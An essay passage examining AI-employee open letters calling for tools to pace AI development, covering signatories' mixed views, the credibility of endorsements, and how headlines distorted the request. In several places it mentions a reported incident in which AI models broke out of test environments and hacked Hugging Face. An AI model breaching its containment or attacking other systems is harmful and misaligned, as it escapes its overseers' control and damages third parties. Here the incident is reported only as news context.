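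thezvi thought that the letter was on the "Pareto frontier", a term from economics for a point where you cannot gain more of one thing without giving up some of another. In his view, the organisers could not have said more without losing signatories. He strongly supports the letter and would have gone further himself, and he does not report how employees reacted to any stronger draft.

Comments some signatories left on the site support part of his claim. In the copy saved by akrolsmir, Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, calls deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that may never be needed. Danny Sawyer of Google expects pacing to be extremely difficult and potentially harmful, but he signed because he would rather have a researched plan than a sudden reaction to a crisis. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not believe the current pace is dangerous yet. All three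 would presumably have refused to sign a demand for an immediate slowdown.

Leaving out the word "extinction" may have helped the organisers less, at least with senior people, since Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed a sentence containing it three years earlier. The omission may have mattered more to ordinary employees, or to the officials in Washington who were supposed to act on the request.

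The softer wording attracted signatories who disagree about basic questions. Luke Bennett of Anthropic wrote that "there is nothing to lose from collectively slowing down", which Song and Sawyer plainly do not accept. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, also of Anthropic, described building systems smarter than humans without knowing how to control them as "insane and suicidal". Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely, and Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while its competitors advanced. Only 70 of the 1,134 signatories had left a comment, so the comments show a range of views but are weak evidence of how common each one is.

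### Why others refused

Some researchers rejected the 2023 letter because they thought it drew attention to the wrong problems. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the first paper the letter cites, accused the organisers of misusing the paper. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* quoted her objection that the paper was about the concentration of power in human hands, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the natural world and to the supply of reliable information, not about AI becoming too powerful. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face called the letter "misdirection" and wanted laws on where companies could use language models, along with more openness about training data.

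The computer scientist Timnit Gebru found it ironic that the signatories wanted to halt models more powerful than GPT-4 while ignoring the problems with GPT-4. She mentioned the poorly paid African workers traumatised by their work on such systems. Winfield signed, although he was also angry about the treatment of content moderators in Kenya.

Bender told Popular Science in *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* that she agreed the labs were in an out-of-control race, but she rejected the letter. Vardi signed it despite disagreeing with nearly everything in it. They differed mainly about the effect of the publicity. Many signatories expected alarm about future AI to make people take today's harms more seriously, while critics expected it to distract people from those harms. This is a factual question, but in the spring of 2023 both sides were largely guessing at the answer.

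Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University accepted that the long-term concerns were valid but predicted, in remarks quoted by Vice, that exaggerating what AI could do would lead companies to lock down their models. He thought this would make security problems harder to fix, because fixing them takes cooperation.

A shorter text did not win these critics over. When the extinction statement appeared, Bender again wanted people to worry about what companies were doing in the name of AI. She compared the statement to shouting "Look a monster!" to distract people, according to CJR. Cutting a letter to one sentence removes objections to its details, but Bender objected to the premise, which was all the one-sentence statement contained.

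Others thought a pause would fail or backfire. According to Fortune (2023), BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, said the proposal was unrealistic and "played into the hands of bad actors". BCS presumably meant that careful developers would stop while reckless ones caught up. The letter's signatories had asked for a verifiable pause but did not explain how anyone would detect a secret training run, so the objection still had some merit.

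Yann LeCun is the best-known absentee from the scientists' letter of October 2026, and his absence is harder to explain. He had told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried about AI wiping out humanity. His reasons, as De Agostini (2026) summarised them from the same interview in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, were that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had done exactly what they were told, inside badly designed test environments full of holes, and that such incidents were entirely preventable. On 12 October, the day before the letter came out, he told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction and that, with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft, according to the South Korean outlet iNews24 (2026).

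This diagnosis seems to support the letter's first recommendation, since disconnecting a model from outside networks is an obvious remedy for a leaky test environment. CNA reported his view of the incidents and that he did not sign, but did not say that one explained the other. He may not have been invited to sign, or he may have objected to the proposed international body. In the interview with Fortune, he was more worried about regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to keep smaller rivals out, than about extinction. He now runs a small rival, AMI Labs, so he has a commercial interest in the question, as the large companies do.

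### Second thoughts

People who regret signing usually qualify their support rather than remove their names. Vice wrote that signatories of the pause letter had "walked back their positions", but it named nobody who had withdrawn. Its examples were Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, who wrote that he did not think "a six month pause is the best idea", and the psychologist Gary Marcus, who said the letter was imperfect but had the right spirit. Their comments sound much like those of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed.

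Some July 2026 signatories immediately added their reservations. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement", because he opposed regulatory capture and distrusted governments with such a powerful technology. A comment box lets people like him sign without seeming to agree with everything, and may bring in some who would otherwise refuse. But few readers will scroll down to the comments, and his name counts towards the total like any other.

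Formal withdrawals may be rare because taking your name off a famous letter is embarrassing and can attract more attention than signing it did. Withdrawals may also go unnoticed, since a name can be removed from a web page without an announcement. Some signatories of the Oregon Petition told *Scientific American* that they would no longer sign it, so a stable list doesn't show that everyone on it still agrees. Anyone could look for unannounced withdrawals from "Pacing the Frontier" by comparing the copy saved by akrolsmir with a later version of the site.

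Signatories can also depart from a text through what they do later. Musk signed the call for a pause in March 2023 and had launched his own AI company, xAI, by July. Jacob Coxon of Anthropic signed the cautious request of July 2026, then quit in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Fortune (2026) placed his exit among the notable safety-motivated departures from AI companies. His views may have hardened over the summer, or he may have been just as frightened when he signed. The list doesn't show which, because his signature looks the same as that of Hadfield, who thought the current pace was still safe.

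### What does a signature show?

Sceptics can fairly object that a signature on a broad text shows little about what the signer believes. Defenders can reply that a coalition needs to agree only on what should happen next. People support seat belt laws for many different reasons, and a legislator who wants to pass one mainly needs their votes.

The reply works fairly well for "Pacing the Frontier". Song and Sawyer are sceptical about pacing but clearly support preparing for it, and so does Clyde, who wants a slowdown soon. The list is good evidence that more than a thousand AI employees want the government to support such preparations.

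The reply fails for the 2023 pause letter, because Baeza-Yates and Perilli signed it without supporting its central request. Their signatures were closer to support for a public debate about AI. The extinction statement is an intermediate case, because its signatories agreed on a priority but not on any measure a government could adopt immediately.

Even the people who signed the July letter may agree on little. Lauren Deason of Meta wrote that people would need much more clarity about what pacing meant, and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. If the US government proposed a legal limit on the size of training runs, Francesca Surraco of Anthropic, who wants binding regulation now, might welcome it. Krisciunas might think it favored the largest companies, and Moore would first want to know whether China had accepted the same limit.

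Organisers could learn much more about signatories' views by putting a few optional questions beside the signature box, much as Struckman and Kupiec did in their forms. They could ask whether development should slow down now, and whether the signer would still support the request if other countries refused to join. Publishing only the totals would protect individuals. The organisers might not like the results, since a letter with 1,134 names would look less united if its signatories were split on whether to slow down.

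## What makes a statement credible to its readers?

Hardly anyone who reads a call to pause or slow AI development can check its main claim. Even the people who build AI systems disagree about how soon those systems will automate AI research, so outsiders have to judge the signers instead. They must decide how much weight to give a signature, though it shows less about a person's beliefs than it seems to.

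### What readers can judge about the signers

Expertise is the easiest quality to see and probably the easiest to overrate. "Pacing the Frontier" made a claim about AI progress and a request about international policy. An engineer at an AI company is well placed to judge the claim, but whether the United States and China could check each other's training runs is closer to an arms inspector's expertise. The Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis (2020) made the same complaint about pandemic petitions in *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era*, pointing out that an infectious disease specialist may know little about economics and an economist little about virology.

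Readers have more trouble judging a signer's honesty, because an expert can sign a text without meaning what it says. Ioannidis and Tom Hardwicke surveyed people who had signed a scientific petition against the idea of "statistical significance". Several had not read the petition, or had read it only after publication, and many disagreed with some of its points. Most had recently used research practices that it condemned.

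Additional signatures make a statement more credible to the extent that the signers studied the evidence separately and reached the same conclusion. If one researcher signs because another did, readers learn almost nothing new. Ioannidis worried about department heads inviting their junior staff to sign, because it is hard to refuse someone who controls your promotion. Four companies employed nearly everyone on the July 2026 list. Colleagues see the same internal results and hear the same arguments, so 533 signatures from Anthropic are much weaker evidence than 533 independent opinions would be.

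Signers may also risk a job or a friendship, or may lose money if somebody acts on the request. A claim that would harm the speaker's interests if acted on is called a statement against interest. American courts have a version of this idea. They normally exclude second-hand remarks as hearsay, but they can admit one if it was so damaging to the speaker's own finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

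### Why a surprising endorsement should persuade more

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a certain claim is true, namely that the world will soon need limits on AI development. A veteran campaigner against AI companies would very likely endorse the claim whether or not it was true. An AI executive would be reluctant to endorse it even if it was true, and almost never would if it was false. The numbers in this table are invented.

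| Speaker | Chance of endorsing if the claim is true | Chance of endorsing if it is false | Reader's belief after an endorsement | Reader's belief after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |
| Executive | 40% | 5% | 77% | 21% |

Bayes' rule gives the last two columns. In the executive's case, the chance that the claim is true and the executive endorses it is 0.3 times 0.4, or 0.12. The chance that the claim is false and the executive endorses it is 0.7 times 0.05, or 0.035. The reader's new belief that the claim is true is 0.12 divided by the sum of these chances, 0.155, which is 77 per cent.

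The executive's endorsement is persuasive because it is eight times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. For the campaigner, the ratio is only about 1.2. A refusal is more informative when it comes from the campaigner. It should make readers much more doubtful of the claim, whereas an executive's refusal is roughly what they would have expected. Similarly, readers learned little from Yann LeCun's absence from the scientists' containment letter of 13 October 2026, because he had already dismissed fears of an AI takeover.

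By the same arithmetic, a second executive's endorsement raises the reader's belief in the claim from 77 to 96 per cent if that executive judged the matter separately, but leaves it at 77 per cent if the second executive always copies the first.

### Newspaper endorsements in 2000 and 2004

Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, tested this reasoning on newspapers that endorsed a candidate for US president. They used a large poll, conducted daily during the 2000 and 2004 campaigns, that recorded which newspaper each person read most, so they could compare a paper's readers before and after its endorsement. The working paper, Knight and Chiang (2008), covers 32,014 people, about 12 per cent of whom were interviewed after their paper's endorsement.

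The economists first estimated how likely each newspaper was to endorse the Democrat, based on its readers' politics and its owner. They put the chance at 90 per cent for the *New York Times* and 17 per cent for the *Dallas Morning News*. In their model, a newspaper gets some evidence about which candidate is better and endorses the Democrat if the evidence for the Democrat is strong enough. A left-leaning newspaper requires less evidence, so readers learn from its endorsement only that the Democrat was not a very poor choice.

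By the model's formula, a *New York Times* endorsement of George W. Bush would have moved readers nine times as far as the paper's actual endorsement of Al Gore, because the chance of a Gore endorsement was 90% and the chance of a Bush endorsement was 10%. Sensible readers cannot expect in advance that the endorsement will, on average, move them towards either candidate, so an unlikely large shift towards Bush has to balance the likely small shift towards Gore.

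Knight and Chiang estimated that the *New York Times*' endorsement of Gore and the *Dallas Morning News*' endorsement of Bush each won over less than 1 per cent of readers. The *Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times*, whose choices were more surprising, each won over about 3 per cent. When Knight and Chiang treated every endorsement as equally credible, they found no significant effect.

The evidence for this pattern is decent but not overwhelming. The result was stronger among politically moderate readers, as expected if endorsements sway people who are open to persuasion. But it was only marginally significant once the economists allowed for different trends in opinion among each paper's readers, and it lost significance when they estimated a paper's leaning from the politics of its whole area instead of its own readers. Newspaper readers also tend to know their paper's politics well,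 while someone looking at a list of 1,134 AI employees may have no idea what to expect of them, and so no reason to be surprised that they signed.

### Warnings from people who sell AI

On the favourable reading, a call for limits on AI is more credible when it comes from an AI employee, just as an endorsement of a Democrat is more credible when it comes from a conservative newspaper. Many AI employees own shares in their company that could lose value in a slowdown. Employees of fiercely rival companies also have less reason to copy one another. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that agreement across so many "bitter rivalries" was a warning that people should heed.

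thezvi thought that even readers who rejected the request should accept one thing from the list, namely that many employees expect automated research to speed up AI soon and are terrified of the result. The first half of this is fairly safe. The second goes too far for a list that includes people who thought the current pace was fine.

The unfavourable reading is that warnings are good for business. Investors may want to own part of a company whose product is so powerful that governments may have to restrain it. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), the former technology executive Steve Dowling called such talk "part fundraising" and "part justifying their existence", and said ego also played a part. Anthropic had raised $30 billion the month before, at a valuation of $380 billion. Rules can also help large companies, which can afford lawyers and safety teams that small rivals cannot.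 This was LeCun's complaint about regulatory capture.

Axios also quoted the opposite view from Paul Keary, the head of the consultancy Teneo, who said that some executives believed their warnings reflected real concern about society. His firm advises executives, so by the logic of the newspaper study, his defense of them should do little to persuade readers.

The unfavourable reading weakens the executive's endorsement in the worked example but does not reverse it. Suppose a warning is such good publicity that the executive would give it 30 per cent of the time even if it was false. An endorsement then raises the reader's belief only from 30 to 36 per cent. A reader who thinks the favourable and unfavourable readings are equally likely would end up at 49 per cent. Someone's profit from a claim is a reason to give their word for it less weight, but it is not evidence that the claim is false.

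"Pacing the Frontier" went against its signers' interests less than it first appears. A company that slows down alone can lose customers and staff to its rivals, but a limit on every company leaves their ranking much the same. Axios compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing although all of them would prefer that nobody raced. A company in that position serves its own interest by asking for outside enforcement, and the experts Nolan interviewed said that the companies wanted a neutral body that could verify a slowdown and hold them all to the same rules. A company in the lead might even gain from a limit that made it harder for others to catch up.

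Some signers also risked more than others. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had their employers' public support. The 253 people from Google and Meta on the launch list apparently did not, so each of their signatures is probably better evidence of personal conviction.

### How to tell concern from self-interest

A general request for "tools" fits both readings, so the details of actual rules would reveal more. A cap on the largest training runs would restrict the companies that can afford them, while a costly licence for every developer would mainly burden small firms. The cynics would have a strong case if the large companies lobbied for the licence and against the cap, but would find the reverse hard to explain.

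An action that costs a company money is better evidence of its concern about AI than a signature. Axios reported that Sam Altman supported pacing AI development and said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. A pause like that costs money, but a company whose AI agents have just hacked two other businesses has legal and commercial reasons to stop for a while, whatever it thinks about the long-term danger. A pause would be much more convincing if it didn't follow an embarrassing incident and competitors carried on training.

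The timing of executives' warnings might also help readers judge their motives. Warnings meant mainly to attract investors should cluster before funding rounds, while warnings prompted by fear should follow alarming discoveries. "Pacing the Frontier" came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, which fits the second pattern, although employees had already been circulating the petition. Anthropic called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June 2026, about four months after its February funding round. But these companies raise money so often that almost any warning will come close to a funding round, so a proper test would have to compare the dates of all the warnings and all the rounds.

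The best evidence of whether executives believe their public warnings about AI would be what they say in private. Lawsuits against technology companies have brought out internal messages before. If AI executives' private messages contained the same fears as their public statements, the theory that they issue warnings to raise money would look weak. Former employees who have given up their shares are another useful check, although some leave with a grudge and others have started rival companies.

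Many executives are probably both worried and self-interested. A founder can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, that their own company is the safest one to build it, and that strict rules would benefit both the world and their company's share price.

### Scientists who take sides

Academics have less money at stake, but many fear that asking for a policy will make them look like activists. John Kotcher had seen this worry at first hand as a communications officer at the US National Academy of Sciences, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*. In 2014 he and his colleagues at George Mason University tested it. They showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, as a co-author explained in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate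 without losing the public's trust?*

A 2017 study tested six versions of a post by a climate scientist named Wilson, ranging from a plain report of a finding to a demand for a specific policy. Five of them did not hurt his credibility or that of his colleagues, according to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*. The exception called for more nuclear power stations. A version calling for limits on emissions from coal plants did his credibility no measurable harm, so the problem was probably the particular policy rather than advocacy itself.

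This is moderately reassuring for a scientist considering signing an AI letter. Only about 200 people read each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a small loss of trust. Another climate scientist, Simon Donner, welcomed the result but warned in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) that it should "not be mistaken as a green light" for scientists to say anything they liked.

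Party politics seems to be a greater risk to credibility. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment on 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read about the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement lowered trust in the journal's knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations, a very large effect for a short message. The share of them who asked to read a *Nature* article about vaccines and new covid variants fell from 37 to 23 per cent. Their trust in American scientists in general also fell, but by much less.

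After *Nature* endorsed Biden, many Trump supporters lost trust in the journal, while Biden supporters trusted it only slightly more. Zhang found little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

Surprise mattered in this experiment too, but here it reduced trust in the endorser. Among Trump supporters, trust in *Nature* fell two to three times as far in those who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as in those who were sure it had happened. When people hear something unexpected from a trusted source, they can change their mind about the subject or about the source. The *Denver Post* readers who changed their minds did so about the candidates, while Trump supporters changed their minds about *Nature*, perhaps because they had thought the journal was neutral and had just learned otherwise.

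None of the main AI calls endorses a candidate or a party, but their subject could become partisan, as climate change did in the United States. In experiments, people rated academics most credible when they kept their politics to themselves, and less credible the more strongly their posts leaned left or right. Organisers can protect themselves by recruiting across party lines, as the Future of Life Institute did in 2025 when Steve Bannon signed the same statement as several of his political opponents. Readers on either side will find signatories they trust on such a list, but also some they dislike.

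### Telling people that experts agree

Researchers have often tested whether people change their minds when they hear that nearly all scientists agree on something. In 2022, Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 of these experiments, covering climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Hearing about the agreement raised people's estimates of how many scientists agreed by about half a standard deviation, but shifted their own beliefs about the facts by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

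Zhang's experiment included a message of this kind. Everyone read a quotation, credited to *Nature*, that 97 per cent of climate scientists think humans are changing the climate. Although the endorsement had damaged the journal's reputation, Trump supporters who had just heard about it were not detectably less likely to believe the figure than those who had not. This may be because most people had made up their minds about the claim years earlier.

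An AI letter cannot show 97 per cent agreement, because a list of signatories, unlike a survey, doesn't measure what share of experts agree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that more than three quarters of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That is a wide majority, but the statement is mild, and the result is far from 97 per cent agreement on a fact. An organiser who presented 400 signatures as a scientific consensus would be claiming something the list could not show, and opponents could respond with their own list.

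### Rival lists of scientists in October 2020

Two groups of scientists published opposing statements during the covid pandemic. In October 2020, the Great Barrington Declaration criticized lockdowns and called on governments to concentrate on protecting the people at highest risk. The John Snow Memorandum replied within days that such protection might not be achievable, and that it was unethical to let a population become immune by catching the disease.

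Readers could not tell from signature counts which statement had more expert support. By April 2021 the Great Barrington Declaration's organisers claimed about 820,000 signatures, more than nine in ten of them from "concerned citizens". They said 13,796 signatories were medical and public health scientists but gave names and affiliations for only 443. The opposing John Snow Memorandum's website listed 3,600 names.

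Supporters of the memorandum often called the declaration a fringe view. In *Citation impact and social media visibility* (2022), Ioannidis tested this by comparing the key signatories named on each document at its release. He counted scientists as top-cited if they ranked in roughly the top 2 per cent of their field.

| Key signatories | Great Barrington | John Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 47 | 34 |
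| Top-cited over their career or in 2019 | 21 (45%) | 15 (44%) |
| With a personal Twitter account, April 2021 | 19 (40%) | 34 (100%) |
| Median Twitter followers | 0 | 31,600 |
| With more than 50,000 followers | 3 | 10 |

The signatories of the Great Barrington Declaration and the John Snow Memorandum were about equally eminent, but the John Snow signatories were far better known on Twitter. Ioannidis concluded that the declaration was clearly not a fringe document, and that its opponents' online reach may have made their view look dominant.

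The flaw in this argument, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explained in *The epidemiologists and the Kardashians* (2022), is that the article addressed the expertise of the signatories and not the prevailing opinion among experts. Ioannidis had measured the eminence of people who had already taken a side, but to learn what most experts think, you have to ask them. Suppose that 9,000 of the world's 10,000 leading scientists favour one policy and 1,000 favour another. The organisers on each side can still find 20 famous names, and comparing the two lists will make the dispute look even.

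Another problem with ranking people within their own fields was that a leading philosopher counted for as much as a leading virologist. Among the top-cited signatories, only the John Snow group had specialists in virology, tropical medicine and the respiratory system. The specialties found only in the Great Barrington group included philosophy and geography, but also paediatrics and statistics, which were clearly relevant.

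Ioannidis also used the "Kardashian index", which divides a scientist's Twitter followers by the number one would expect from their citations. The expected number is 43.3 × C^0.32, where C is the scientist's total citations, so someone with 10,000 citations should have about 825 followers. A score above 5 supposedly marks a "Science Kardashian", and signatories with more than 50,000 followers scored between 363 and 2,569. The blogger Orac (2022) objected in *John Ioannidis vs the science Kardashian* that the index had always been a joke about scientists' obsession with citation counts. Gelman took Ioannidis's whole article for satire until his readers persuaded him that it was partly serious.

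The claim that Twitter shaped public opinion is the weakest part, because Ioannidis did not study the public. He had no follower counts from before the pandemic and thought that many of these scientists had gained most of their followers during it. News coverage may have brought them followers, rather than the reverse.

Readers could also reasonably wonder about his own position. He had signed neither document, but Gelman described him as a backer of the declaration. In 2020 he had written, correctly, that signatories' credentials do little to show whether their claims are true. His later counting of credentials fits poorly with that principle.

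Accusations of conflicts of interest also became part of the dispute. The key John Snow signatories had published a long list of their potential conflicts in *The Lancet*, while the Great Barrington leaders denied having any. Ioannidis cited experiments in which an alleged conflict of interest damaged a scientific claim's credibility as much as an allegation of outright fraud did. If so, accusing AI executives of self-interest will make many readers trust them less, whether or not the accusation is fair. The July 2026 list at least discloses AI employees' main conflict, because it shows each signer's employer beside their name.

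### Does it matter who delivers an AI warning?

A direct test would show people the same AI warning from different speakers, such as a scientist, an executive, an employee or a celebrity. Researchers have published many tests of AI messages since 2025, but most varied the message rather than the speaker.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested themes on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Extinction came last in every demographic group. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) found, in focus groups held in July and August 2026, that the most effective story for both conservative and liberal men and women began with present harms, moved on to the Hugging Face breach, and then turned to future catastrophe.

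People who come to a talk about extinction can take the risk seriously. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, at a Harvard book talk, the audience's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from unrestrained AI development rose from 50 per cent beforehand to 70 per cent afterwards. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates least. But an audience that starts at 50 per cent is not typical of the public, and one event is not enough to separate the effect of the speaker from that of the argument.

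*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* came closer to testing whether the speaker matters. AI experts each read one of four passages, chosen at random. One was by Stuart Russell, picked as a highly esteemed expert. Another, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, was picked for its vivid picture of the near future. Each author's text was different, so any difference in the experts' reactions could come from either the text or the author's name.

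An experiment from China, described by Meijuan Zhang (2026) in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, comes closest to a direct test. In April 2026, 635 adults read about a visible or an invisible AI risk from one of six sources: scientists, AI companies, governments, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI system. They then rated the information's credibility and their own fear of AI. The design separates scientists from companies, the comparison that matters most for AI letters, but has no category for employees who speak for themselves. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences between any two sources, of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

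Who delivers a statement may well have little influence on how readers respond. In an online experiment about AI's effect on the environment, positive and negative messages changed people's views of regulation, but it hardly mattered whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. However, neither speaker had an obvious stake in the answer. An AI executive does, and a warning from one might persuade some readers more and others less. An average across all readers would hide that variation.

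## How does a statement become widely known?

Most people who hear about an open letter learn of it from a journalist and never read the letter itself. Organisers therefore need a text that careful people will sign and a story that a busy editor will run, under a headline that may have room for only a dozen words.

### What turns a web page into a story

A reporter who gets the text early has time to call signatories and ask companies for comment. Organisers can offer early access to many outlets under an embargo or to one outlet as an exclusive. In May 2026, for example, 32 members of the US House of Representatives wrote to the National Cyber Director about the many software flaws that new AI models were uncovering. Axios' *AI+ Government* noted that the letter had been "shared first with Axios". An exclusive encourages one outlet to give a modest document prominent coverage, but rival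 outlets may be less keen to cover it.

Bloomberg reported on "Pacing the Frontier" before it was published, perhaps without any arrangement with the organisers. According to a summary of that story in Baton Rouge Business Report's *AI’s race to the future faces a new question*, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were circulating a petition, colleagues at Google DeepMind also had it, and it was unclear how many would sign. Bloomberg's source could have been an organiser or any employee who had received the text. Bloomberg was probably ahead of the launch stories by a day or so at most, because the news aggregator Byoviral, in *More Than 1,100 AI Workers Call for US to Pace Tech Growth* (2026), listed the summary and the launch stories as the same number of days old.

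Famous signatories help most with people who know nothing about the subject. "The names are the story," The Next Web wrote of the July letter, before listing Dario Amodei and several chief scientists. Few of those names are well known outside the industry, and many headline writers used the number of signatories instead. The organisers also used the number. In the copy of the site saved by akrolsmir, the preview text for shared links is "A statement from over 1000 employees of frontier AI companies", which leaves out what the employees want.

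The signatories made their request in one sentence, which suited reporters with little space. CNN, Bloomberg and The Next Web all quoted from it, and almost every detailed report included the words "deliberately pace".

A recent event gives editors a reason to run a story now. For the July letter, that event was OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Metz and Ghaffary mentioned the break-in in their first sentence, and one of the titles on Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) said the request had come "after models broke loose". The letter itself doesn't mention the break-in. Its signatories said they were worried about automated AI research, but someone who read only the news could easily have thought they were responding to a security failure.

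### The missing week in March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, but major newspapers didn't cover it until 29 March. Counting from the letter's date therefore makes public reactions look a week slower than they were. *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* both began their headlines with Elon Musk, who was much better known for cars and rockets than for AI research.

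Reactions from other famous people then led to new stories. Bill Gates said on 4 April that asking one group to pause would not solve the challenges. Ten days later, news sites reported Sam Altman's complaint that an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. An error in a draft can therefore keep drawing coverage after the draft is replaced, if enough people have seen it.

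The letter also gave journalists a date for follow-up stories. A six-month pause starting on 22 March would have ended on 22 September, and news sites ran articles that week about what had become of it. The institute published its own review on the first anniversary. The July 2026 signatories set no deadline, so reporters have no obvious date for checking whether the US government has done what the signatories wanted.

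### Headlines beside the text

The July signatories requested tools that someone would have to build and then decide to use before AI development slowed. Within a day, the request had reached television viewers in Orlando through WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026) and advertising executives through MediaPost's *AI Developers Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry* (2026). Both headlines omitted these steps and presented the request as a call for a slowdown.

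| Report | Request in the headline | Request in the article or summary |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | "calling for a slowdown" | Opens with a plea to slow development, then quotes the request for tools |
| WFTV | "slow pace of A.I. development" | A "more cautious approach" |
| Notebookcheck | "slow AI down" | Tools to slow development "if necessary" |
| Metz and Ghaffary | "pace tech growth" | An international effort to help set the pace, "if needed" |
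| Nolan | "building an AI slowdown plan" | Tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary" |
| The Next Web | "a way to slow AI down" | "It is not a call to stop" |

Most of these reporters evidently understood the request, since their articles were more accurate than the headlines. "Pace" is an unusual verb for a headline, and "slow" is clearer. "Slow" is also fairly close to what the signatories meant, since they wrote about buying time and about the pressure on companies not to slow down alone, and AI companies don't need an international effort to go faster. The headline writers mainly left out the condition, which made a large political difference even though the wording changed little.

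Some outlets changed other details besides the timing. Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* described the requested tools as regulation. GigaLaw's *OpenAI, Anthropic Ask U.S. Government to 'Deliberately Pace' AI Development* presented the companies as the petitioners, though the text below it correctly explained that they had only endorsed their employees' letter. People Matters cited Bloomberg as reporting that staff wanted efforts to "deliberately slow" the most advanced systems, but omitted Bloomberg's qualifier "if needed".

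The request changed in translation too. enikos.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* said that the signatories wanted to delay the release of the most advanced models. They had not mentioned delaying releases, and a company could hold back every product while still automating its research at full speed. The article also mentions that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release in April, which may have caused the confusion. Further down, it translates the request as one for tools for the "deliberate slowing" of AI. The Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网) made a smaller error in *1100名AI巨头员工联名上书，要求美国放慢AI发展速度* (2026). The headline said that staff had asked the United States to slow AI down, but the article accurately described a request for a way to control its speed when necessary.

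Some coverage was accurate. Shivam kept the sense of preparation in the headline *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* by adding one word, "ready". A few days later, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described tools for slowing development "if AI begins advancing beyond human control", which is very close to what the signatories wrote.

A single article can also have several descriptions, because publishers often write separate titles for the page, search engines and social media. VandeHei and Allen's column *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), published on 2 December, had the headline "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!" According to its summary, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had pleaded for "strict limits", and according to its browser title, they were begging for "new regulations". Stopping, limiting and regulating AI are quite different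 policies, and which one readers saw first depended on how they found the column.

### One reporter's phrase, many outlets

Several outlets can run similar headlines without their journalists having each read the letter and reached the same view. ABC7 in San Francisco ran CNN's story under CNN's headline, as stations that subscribe to a news wire often do. MediaPost wrote that the signatories were urging the government to slow development "so safety and security measures can catch up", which is nearly the same as CNN's opening sentence. The word "slow" in all three places may therefore have been one reporter's choice.

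An early description of a statement can stay in use for weeks. On 9 September, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentioned the letter as background to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Its sentence closely matches the opening sentence of Metz and Ghaffary's launch-day story, including the figure of "more than 1,100" signatories, although the list had passed 1,300 by the start of August.

Copying also preserves good descriptions. Bloomberg's reporters wrote of "a mechanism that would help 'deliberately pace' AI development", so readers in September got a reasonable account of the request along with an old number. Organisers therefore have good reason to spend time with the first reporter, whose wording other newsrooms may reuse without opening the letter.

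Misdescribing a statement affects the argument that follows. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, quoted by The Next Web, objected, "It is their company. They could just stop." This is a good reply to executives who want a slowdown now, but a weaker one to people who want a way to slow every company together. Sinofsky may have read the whole letter and not believed the part about competitive pressure. thezvi complained that many opponents began by ignoring the difference between preparing and acting, "whether or not they even noticed" it.

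Research on health news suggests that careful wording at the source reduces exaggeration but does not prevent it. In 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared press releases from 20 British universities with the resulting news stories. Stories overstated causal claims 81 per cent of the time when the press release did, and 18 per cent of the time when it did not. This is a correlation, and journalists may exaggerate the same kinds of finding that press officers do. But if the pattern holds for open letters, organisers can expect some overstatement in news coverage however carefully they write.

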